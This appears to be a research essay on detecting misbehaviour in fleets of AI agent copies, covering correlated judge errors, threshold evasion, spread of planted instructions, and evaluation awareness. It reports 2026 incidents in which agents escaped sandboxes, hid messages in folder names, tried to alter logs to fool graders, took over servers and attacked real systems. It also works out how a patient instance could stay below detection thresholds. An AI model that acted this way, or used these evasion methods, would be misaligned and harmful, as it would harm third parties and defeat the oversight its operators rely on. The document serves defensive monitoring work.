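Suppose an instance may delete a database only if at least two of three other instances approve, and each reviewer wrongly approves 10% of harmful deletions. If the reviewers err independently, at least two of them will wrongly approve 2.8% of harmful deletions. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10%, the same as with a single reviewer.

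Outlier detection, mutual checking and voting all assume that most members of a group behave well and that their mistakes are largely independent. Copies of one model can easily break this assumption. They may share a flaw, or a misbehaving copy may imitate the others or lead them to misbehave too.

### Faults that most members share

A common-mode failure affects many members of a group at once because they share its cause. O'Keeffe notes that detectors that learn normal behaviour from the swarm itself "cannot easily detect faults affecting a majority of robots", such as those caused by a harsh environment. If mud slows every robot by half, each one looks normal next to the others. O'Keeffe therefore still sees a use for models of normal behaviour that engineers prepare in advance, alongside comparison with peers.

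The copies in an AI fleet share their weights and often their instructions and tools. If a model tends to report that its code passes tests it hasn't run, every copy may have that tendency. A detector that looks for rare behaviour might then flag the one copy that does run the tests.

Even if only one instance receives the input that triggers a shared flaw, asking another copy to check its work is risky, because the checker reads the same input and may fail in the same way.

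### Separate programs that failed together

Engineers hoped to avoid shared software faults through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the programs' outputs decides the result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The experimenters then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

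Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

The published counts also make it possible to calculate how well a vote among three randomly chosen programs would have worked:

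| | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | 702 |
| At least two of three programs, if failures were independent | 1 |
| At least two of three programs, from the actual counts | 37 |

So voting would have cut failures by a factor of about 19, a worthwhile gain, but it would have cut them by a factor of more than 600 if the failures had been independent.

The students' shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They did not think the specification was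 to blame.

They also warned that the result came from one small program and might not apply to others. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that versions fail independently when the system must almost never fail. The question matters again because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

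### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

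The overlap can be larger on specialised material. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

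These shared errors also make models lenient judges of similar models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge accepted any wrong answer that it would have given itself. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider. If an operator uses a fleet's own model to monitor the fleet, the monitor will likewise tend to approve mistakes that it would make itself.

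### What many similar judges are worth

A simple formula estimates how much independent information a group of judges provides. If *n* judges have errors with the same variance σ² and every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average error is

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)·ρ) / n

With independent judges it would be σ² / n. The effective number of judges is the number of independent ones whose average would have the same variance:

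n(eff) = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

| Judges | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

However many judges there are, the effective number of independent judges stays below 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.3, 10,000 judges are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, which is hardly more than 100 judges would provide.

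Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the correlations in a panel that checked labels for online shopping, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that choose the better of two answers:

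| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: various models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

In most of these panels, the judges run on different models. Copies with identical weights probably share more errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

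*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explains that the formula for the effective number describes the averaging of errors on a common scale. The effective number therefore doesn't show how often a majority vote will be right. The *SynthAVE* panel was worth only 2.6 votes but still did better than each of its members. Kohli's panel beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on one set of questions and lost to it on two others.

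Suppose the three reviewers of a database deletion all follow one shared judgement half of the time and judge independently otherwise, which gives a correlation of 0.5. They then wrongly approve 6.4% of harmful deletions. Even a thousand reviewers would wrongly approve 5%, because the shared judgement is wrong 10% of the time and decides half of the cases.

### Different models and fixed rules

One remedy is to use different models as checkers, though choosing them from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones therefore doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8.

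The small models were also much less accurate, so the majority vote's accuracy rose only modestly, from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of three leading models scored 93.3%. Weighting the votes more cleverly doesn't solve the problem either. In Kohli's tests, established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the right answers.

An operator can also check the fleet against fixed written rules, such as a ban on emailing customer data outside the company. This check works even if every instance breaks the rule, because it doesn't depend on what the majority does. Ordinary software is best for this where possible, since a language model may have the same blind spot as the instances it checks.

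Fixed rules cover only what somebody thought of beforehand, and people have to update them when the fleet's tasks change. An error in a rule also affects every instance, so the rule can cause a common-mode failure. For judgements that rules can't cover, Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers. This shows the operator which mistakes the judges share, and so how far to trust their agreement.

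### Staying within the normal range

Comparison fails when members share a flaw, and a malicious member can also defeat it deliberately by keeping its visible behaviour close to that of the others. Some of the robots studied by Zakir and colleagues did this by reporting values just inside the accepted range. Staying close to the others limits how much harm a member can do at a time, provided that the harm shows up in what the detector measures.

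To see how strong this limit is, suppose that the harm in each window of observation is proportional to how far the member's score shifts from normal, in standard deviations. The fleet has 10,000 members, and the operator adds up each member's scores and sets the threshold for one false flag on average, which is 3.72 standard deviations. To have an even chance of escaping over *m* windows, the member must keep its average shift to

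3.72 / √m

and the total harm is this shift times *m*, or 3.72 · √m.

| Windows | Shift per window | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.72 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 37 |
| 400 | 0.19 | 74 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 372 |

Observing a member for four times as long halves the harm it can hide in each window but doubles the total, so a patient member can do more damage overall. Ending instances after a limited time may therefore help, if a fresh copy can continue the work. Hiding this way is harder for many members. If 100 instances each took an even chance of being flagged, the operator would flag about 50 of them, and investigating those would probably expose the method.

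A detector cannot catch harm that leaves the behaviour it measures unchanged. An instance that occasionally adds a hidden weakness to the code it writes may make the same number of tool calls, in the same order, as an honest one. A detector that measures only tool calls would then miss it, however long the operator waits. The detector should therefore measure features as close as possible to the harm itself, such as what the code does when it runs or who receives a file.

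### Behaviour under test

Operators often choose thresholds from test runs, and they can investigate a suspect by replaying its context on fresh copies. Both practices assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary work, which may not be true of models that recognise tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

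cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's automated audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal state indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether this made the behaviour better or worse.

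A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can make it behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers only one task.

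OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the other direction. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose had large and opposite effects on its performance.

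A threshold based on test runs could therefore be too strict or too loose. It seems safer to base the threshold on ordinary runs that people have checked, and to make replays look as much like the original task as possible.

### A minority that shifts the rest

Copies that read one another's messages can also change one another's behaviour. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) measured how far a few agents can shift the others. Twelve copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, had to decide whether to pass a security alert on to a human or dismiss it. The software repeatedly paired agents at random, and each agent chose before learning its partner's choice. The agents remembered their last five encounters. Each was told it would gain 100 points for matching its partner and lose 50 for differing.

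After 15 rounds with only honest agents, the experimenters replaced some of these agents with ones that always dismissed the alert. In the main tests the alert was borderline, so dismissing it was not clearly wrong.

Magistrali and Shani predicted the effect from the honest rounds alone. They first measured g(d), the probability that an agent dismisses the alert when *d* of its last five partners did so. If *k* of the *N* agents always dismiss and the honest ones do so with probability *m*, the share of dismissals that an agent sees is about

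φ = ((N − k)·m + k) / N

With four such agents out of 12 and an *m* of 0.65, this is 77%. The forecast is the value of *m* that reproduces itself when the honest agents respond to what they see:

m = Σ (from d = 0 to 5) C(5, d) · φ^d · (1 − φ)^(5−d) · g(d)

| Agents out of 12 that always dismiss | Forecast for the honest agents | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
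| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The same curve predicted the behaviour of groups of up to 48 agents, including groups of 24, to within five percentage points, though its forecasts tended to be slightly high. That margin is loose, since a constant guess of 65% would also have met it in the three cases above, but the curve's forecasts in those cases were accurate to well within five points.

Testing a single copy was a poorer guide to how a group would behave. Two of the alerts differed only in one minor record. A lone agent dismissed them at rates about four percentage points apart, but in a group of honest agents the gap was 28 points.

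The attackers had more influence when they gave reasons for dismissing the alert. With three attackers, dismissals of one alert rose by 21 percentage points when the honest agents could not read one another's reasons, but did not rise when they could. But sharing reasons was not a reliable defence. On another alert, sharing made agents dismiss it more often even without attackers, and an attacked group that shared reasons reached sustained dismissal sooner than one that saw random words instead of reasons.

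The influence mostly faded once the attackers were gone. When the experimenters replaced six attackers with honest agents, the average returned close to its earlier level, whether the attack had lasted 5 or 30 rounds. In another test, they removed the attackers without replacing them. All four groups recovered on average, but each later relapsed for a time, with at least three quarters of its agents dismissing the alert.

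This influence makes the attackers stand out less. If successive decisions are independent, an honest agent has a 0.7% chance of dismissing ten alerts in a row when there are two attackers, and a 2.3% chance when there are five. An unbroken run of dismissals is therefore weaker evidence against an attacker when there are five.

These attackers made up at least a sixth of the group, and the agents had instructions to agree. By the same formula, a single attacker among 10,000 randomly paired agents would hardly change what the others see. The danger is greater if the fleet works in small teams, because one bad member is a large share of a small team. The main results also come from one small model, and it isn't clear how well they apply to stronger ones.

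### When the outlier becomes the norm

A planted instruction can spread further than ordinary influence because an agent that obeys it may repeat it in messages or shared files, and the agents that read those may do the same. Chu (2026) warns in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that one compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to others that trust it until the whole network is affected. Chu also describes MINJA, an attack with a 98% success rate that plants false entries in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries. If many instances share that memory, one entry can reach all of them even if they never message each other.

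Chu found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, and the speed of spread in a real fleet would depend on how its agents communicate. A standard model of epidemics can still show what different speeds would mean. If each affected instance passes the instruction on to *β* others per hour, and *i* is the share of the fleet already affected, then

di/dt = β · i · (1 − i)

The factor (1 − i) is there because passing the instruction to an instance that already has it changes nothing. At first, the number of affected instances doubles every ln 2 / β hours. In a fleet of 10,000 that starts with one affected instance, the spread looks like this:

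| Time, in initial doubling times | Affected instances |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 7 | 126 |
| 10 | 929 |
| 13.3 | 5,000 |
| 17 | 9,291 |

OpenAI's agents on the Navier–Stokes problem each sent about three messages an hour. In a fleet with that rate, if one new agent read each message and 23% of messages from affected agents passed on the instruction causing the misbehaviour, the number of affected agents would double every hour. Half the fleet would be affected after about 13 hours. The misbehaviour would stay rare for most of that time, then become normal within a few doublings. But detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in a fleet this size takes 116 windows, or about 19 hours if each lasts ten minutes.

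Stopping the spread requires much faster detection than that. An affected instance that the operator removes after *T* hours has passed the instruction on to about β·T others, so the spread dies out only if

β · T < 1

With a doubling time of one hour, *β* is 0.69 and the operator has to remove each affected instance within 1.44 hours on average. Halving the number of messages that agents exchange would double the time available.

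The spread provides some extra evidence. Once 100 instances behave oddly in the same way, they may form a visible cluster even if no single one crosses the threshold, and the operator may be able to trace the instruction's source through their messages. But the cluster stands out only while most of the fleet is unaffected. Once more than half the instances are affected, a detector that is calibrated to the current majority will start to flag the unaffected ones. The operator should therefore keep a baseline from before the spread and not let the detector update it automatically.

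## Watching a working fleet and acting on an alarm

Robots in a swarm rely on one another partly because nobody can see or control all of them at once, but the operator of an AI fleet usually can. The operator can record every instance's messages and tool calls in one log, give each instance its own identity, pause any instance at any time, and run the same task again on a fresh copy.

The operator has to set these powers up in advance. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many agents had the same credential for a server that supplied software packages. A shared credential makes it harder to tell which agent did what. Some agents also tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that automatic graders wouldn't notice cheating. None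 of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs its monitors read, but an operator whose agents could edit those logs would have little evidence to act on.

Detection is also harder in a fleet than in a swarm for two reasons. A foraging robot searches, signals or carries something home, so six yes/no questions can describe most of what it does, but an agent with a code interpreter has no such short list of normal behaviours. People also can't read much of what a fleet produces. After an incident of its own that month, UK AISI scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. At five seconds per message, one person would need about 5,500 hours to read them, or roughly three working years.

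### Central and local monitoring

A central monitor collects records from all the instances and checks them for misbehaviour. A local monitor checks a single instance, usually from the program that runs its tools.

| | Central | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | All the records have to reach one place, and a model has to read them | Each check reads little, but the operator runs thousands of them |
| Delay | Usually finds an action after it has happened | Can stop an action before it happens |
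| View | Patterns across instances | One instance |
| Failure | One fault can blind the operator to the whole fleet | Checks fail one at a time, unless they share a flaw |

OpenAI's agents on the Navier–Stokes problem wrote a combined 410,000 or so tokens a second, so a central monitor would need a first stage that uses little compute to keep up. But some misbehaviour is visible only to a monitor that watches all the agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face left one another messages in the names of folders on the package server. Hundreds of oddly named folders look suspicious, even though any one of them looks harmless. In the robot simulations of Oğuz and colleagues, a central monitor also did better than the robots themselves when faults were rare.

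It seems best to use both local checks for single dangerous actions and a central monitor for patterns. OpenAI recommends several overlapping controls that don't depend on one another, because agents may attack the controls.

### Faulty processors in data centres

Data centres have a similar problem with processors. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Google engineers reported that a few processor cores per several thousand machines sometimes miscalculate without crashing or reporting an error. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Meta engineers traced lost files to a core that calculated the integer part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156, so the software treated a file as empty. Meta found hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. A 2023 study of more than a million processors at Alibaba found 3.6 faulty ones per 10,000.

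The main way to find faulty cores is a known-answer test, a calculation whose correct result the tester already has. The tests need repeating because a core may fail only with certain numbers or at certain temperatures. Meta runs short tests alongside normal work and longer ones when a machine is out of service for maintenance. The short tests found about 70% of the faults within 15 days, while the longer ones found more but took six months to cover the fleet. At Google, further testing confirmed faults in about half of the cores that engineers suspected. The rest were wrongly suspected or had faults that nobody could reproduce.

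Large AI training runs have made these faults more important, because one bad chip can spoil a calculation shared by thousands of chips. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models (2024) attributes six of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training to silent data corruption. In its first Gemini report (2023), Google expected such errors to affect training every week or two. Its engineers found the faulty hardware partly by replaying the same calculation exactly and checking whether the result changed.

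Known-answer tests carry over to faults in the machines that run an AI fleet. An operator could regularly send the same prompts to every server and look for one whose answers differ. This might have caught the misconfigured servers that corrupted Claude's output in 2025. Since healthy servers don't always return identical text, the operator would have to compare many answers from each server instead of one. Repeated testing and taking a suspect server out of service while testing it also carry over.

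The tests are much less effective against misbehaviour that a particular context triggers. A standard prompt doesn't contain the planted instruction or the impossible task, so an instance that would misbehave when given either one still passes. Exact replay can show that a processor is faulty if its answer changes the second time, but it works less well on AI agents because a healthy agent's answer may change too.

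### How companies monitor their agents

Google offers its customers a monitoring service called Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes its two-stage screening, in which a statistical pass that takes little compute scans all traffic and a language model examines the unusual sessions. In one example, an agent that lists a shop's inventory calls its tool repeatedly until it has fetched the entire catalogue. The pattern is unusual, although no call causes an error or clearly breaks a rule.

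The service looks for tool misuse, abuse of permissions, faults that spread between agents, and agents that abandon their role. Each finding comes with a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions. Customers have to log the agents' full inputs and outputs. The service does not discover agents that fail to meet its requirements, so an operator could have unmonitored agents without noticing.

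AI developers also monitor the agents they use internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring that reads records afterwards from measures that block actions, such as sandboxes (isolated environments), classifiers and reviews of code changes. OpenAI monitors its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Before the July incident, OpenAI focused on agents that wrote code for its staff and paid less attention to research and testing, where the incident occurred.

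The largest published search followed several cases in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts:

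| Stage | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses | 481 million |
| Flagged and passed to Claude for review | 9.2 million (1.9%) |
| Runs in the four known incidents | 7 |

It found no other cases as serious. The first stage looked for internet access, not misbehaviour, so the 1.9% isn't a false positive rate in the usual sense, but it does give an idea of the work involved. Claude had to review about 1.3 million transcripts for each run that belonged to an incident.

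Anthropic also tested whether its current monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that reads the chain of thought afterwards missed the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor treated its actions as harmless.

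METR, an independent evaluator, has doubts about this monitoring. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed little risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version of the report made them think the monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

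### The attack on a software project

In late July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well several models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately turned internet access on and the models' cyber safeguards off. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer spotted and rejected the code, according to a passage from the institute quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

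According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. But the activity ran from 25 to 28 July, according to the institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026). So detection took up to three days, and it came from network traffic rather than anything the agents had written.

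The institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, which leaves one among the other models' 79. The behaviour was common enough in Mythos 5, at 21% of runs, that a detector comparing the model only with its own copies might have found little to flag. A comparison between models, like Hodoscope's, would have had a better chance.

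In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran the model in simulated replicas of the test. It often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

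### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and were supposed to have no internet access. Some looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks, exploited flaws in the package server to get online, and found Hugging Face passwords and keys that people had accidentally published. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

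There were several chances to stop them earlier:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool reported agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed a crash of the package server, which agents had taken over | OpenAI rebuilt the server, withdrew the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
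| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual use of the package server's accounts | OpenAI stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents had got online again by 8 July, eleven days before the last alert, and they entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, after about two and a half days. The company had discovered the intrusion independently, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which a language model sorts security alerts and looks for connections between them. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

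Better detection alone would not have been enough. The staff who investigated on 27 June correctly found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems, but they did not treat this as a reason to stop. OpenAI adds that the importance of the agents' messages was not apparent to the leaders in charge of incident response in early July.

OpenAI later applied its current safeguards to the case. Its chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. A second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tried it on. In preliminary tests with the instructions and software that customers' agents use, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. These results probably overstate the safeguards' effectiveness somewhat, since OpenAI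 already knew what to look for and had used that knowledge to improve its methods.

### Replaying a case on fresh copies

To replay a case, the operator restores the record up to a chosen point, lets fresh copies continue from there in a sealed environment, and counts how many misbehave. It can then change one thing at a time to find the cause. Anthropic did this with the incidents from its own tests:

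| What Anthropic changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real | It still attacked, though it more often acknowledged possible harm |
| Gave Mythos 5 unambiguous proof | It stopped |
| Added clues to Claude Opus 4.7's record that nobody had authorised the attack | It attacked much less often |
| Reran an internal research model that had stopped by itself | It continued the attack in most of the new runs |

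The last result shows why a single run is weak evidence of how a model behaves. The research model had stopped when it identified its target as real, but that may have been luck.

Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident one at a time, without anything that came before. These copies were much more likely than the original instance to recognise signs of a real system. So a copy that sees only the evidence may avoid a mistake that it might repeat if it read the same context as the original. A human or AI reviewer should probably look at what an instance did before reading its explanation.

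Replays have limits too. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic's newer models misbehaved only after correctly stating that it was simulated, so it is unclear how often they would misbehave in reality.

The number of replays matters as well. If a context makes a copy misbehave with probability *q*, the chance that *n* replays include at least one case is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If the rate were the same as for Mythos 5 in the British test, 9 in 43, three replays would have about a 50% chance of showing no cases, and it would take 13 to have a 95% chance of showing at least one. If the rate were 1%, it would take about 300 for the same chance. If 50 replays show no cases, the rate could still be up to about 6%.

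### Responding to an alarm

An operator can pause a suspect, restart it, remove some of its permissions or replace it with a different model:

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | What it may leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Lost time, also for instances that are waiting for its results | Anything it has already sent or started |
| Restart with an empty context | Work since the last saved point | The same input may trigger the same behaviour |
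| Remove permissions | The task may fail | It can still mislead other instances |
| Replace with another model | Poorer work if the other model is weaker, and new measurements of what is normal | Whatever the first model left behind |

An operator that runs the model itself could also correct the suspect agent's activations, as AcMAS does. The operator should save the record before taking any action, because a restart would destroy the context needed for a replay.

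Removing permissions can backfire, because an instance that loses access to something it needs may look for another way to get it. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing. An operator who removes permissions should therefore also give the instance a way to report that it can't finish the task.

How sure the operator needs to be depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm and *H* the harm that acting on a real one prevents. Acting is worthwhile if p·H is more than (1 − p)·C, which means

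p > C / (C + H)

If the harm is 1,000 times as bad as pausing an honest instance, a pause is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.1%. Discarding a day's work might be as bad as 50 pauses, so it would require a chance of about 5%. In the earlier example of one misbehaving instance among 10,000, an alarm had a 0.9% chance of being real after one test and a 47% chance after two. The operator could therefore pause an instance after the first test but should wait for the second before discarding its work.

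OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. The amount of work lost depends on how many instances have to stop. Pausing 100 honest instances for half an hour loses 50 hours of agents' work, while pausing a whole fleet of 10,000 loses 5,000 hours. If a person spends half an hour on each of the 100 alerts, that also takes 50 hours of staff time, which probably costs more than the agents' time.

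The operator may also have to inform the authorities. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody could soon be killed or badly hurt (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*).

### Checking the other copies

A confirmed case of misbehaviour by one AI instance is a reason to suspect the others, because copies may behave the same way in the same context. When engineers confirm that a processor core is faulty, by contrast, they can remove it and have little reason to suspect the core next to it. If 1,000 instances had met the conditions of the British test, about 209 would have misbehaved at Mythos 5's rate. In the Opus 4.7 incident, instances in four separate runs of the same test attacked the same real company.

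The operator should therefore first look for instances that share whatever set off the confirmed case. In ExploitGym, this was often a task that no model had solved. Such tasks made up 198 of the 898 tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Searching first among agents stuck on unsolved tasks would have found most of the discussion quickly.

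Instances that share a server, files or messages with the confirmed case also need checking, even if they run on another model. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found signing keys and code that the earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts the models had created and disable 311 folders of software packages that agents had used for messages. They shut down the research model's family by 23 July, but found another version still running six days later.
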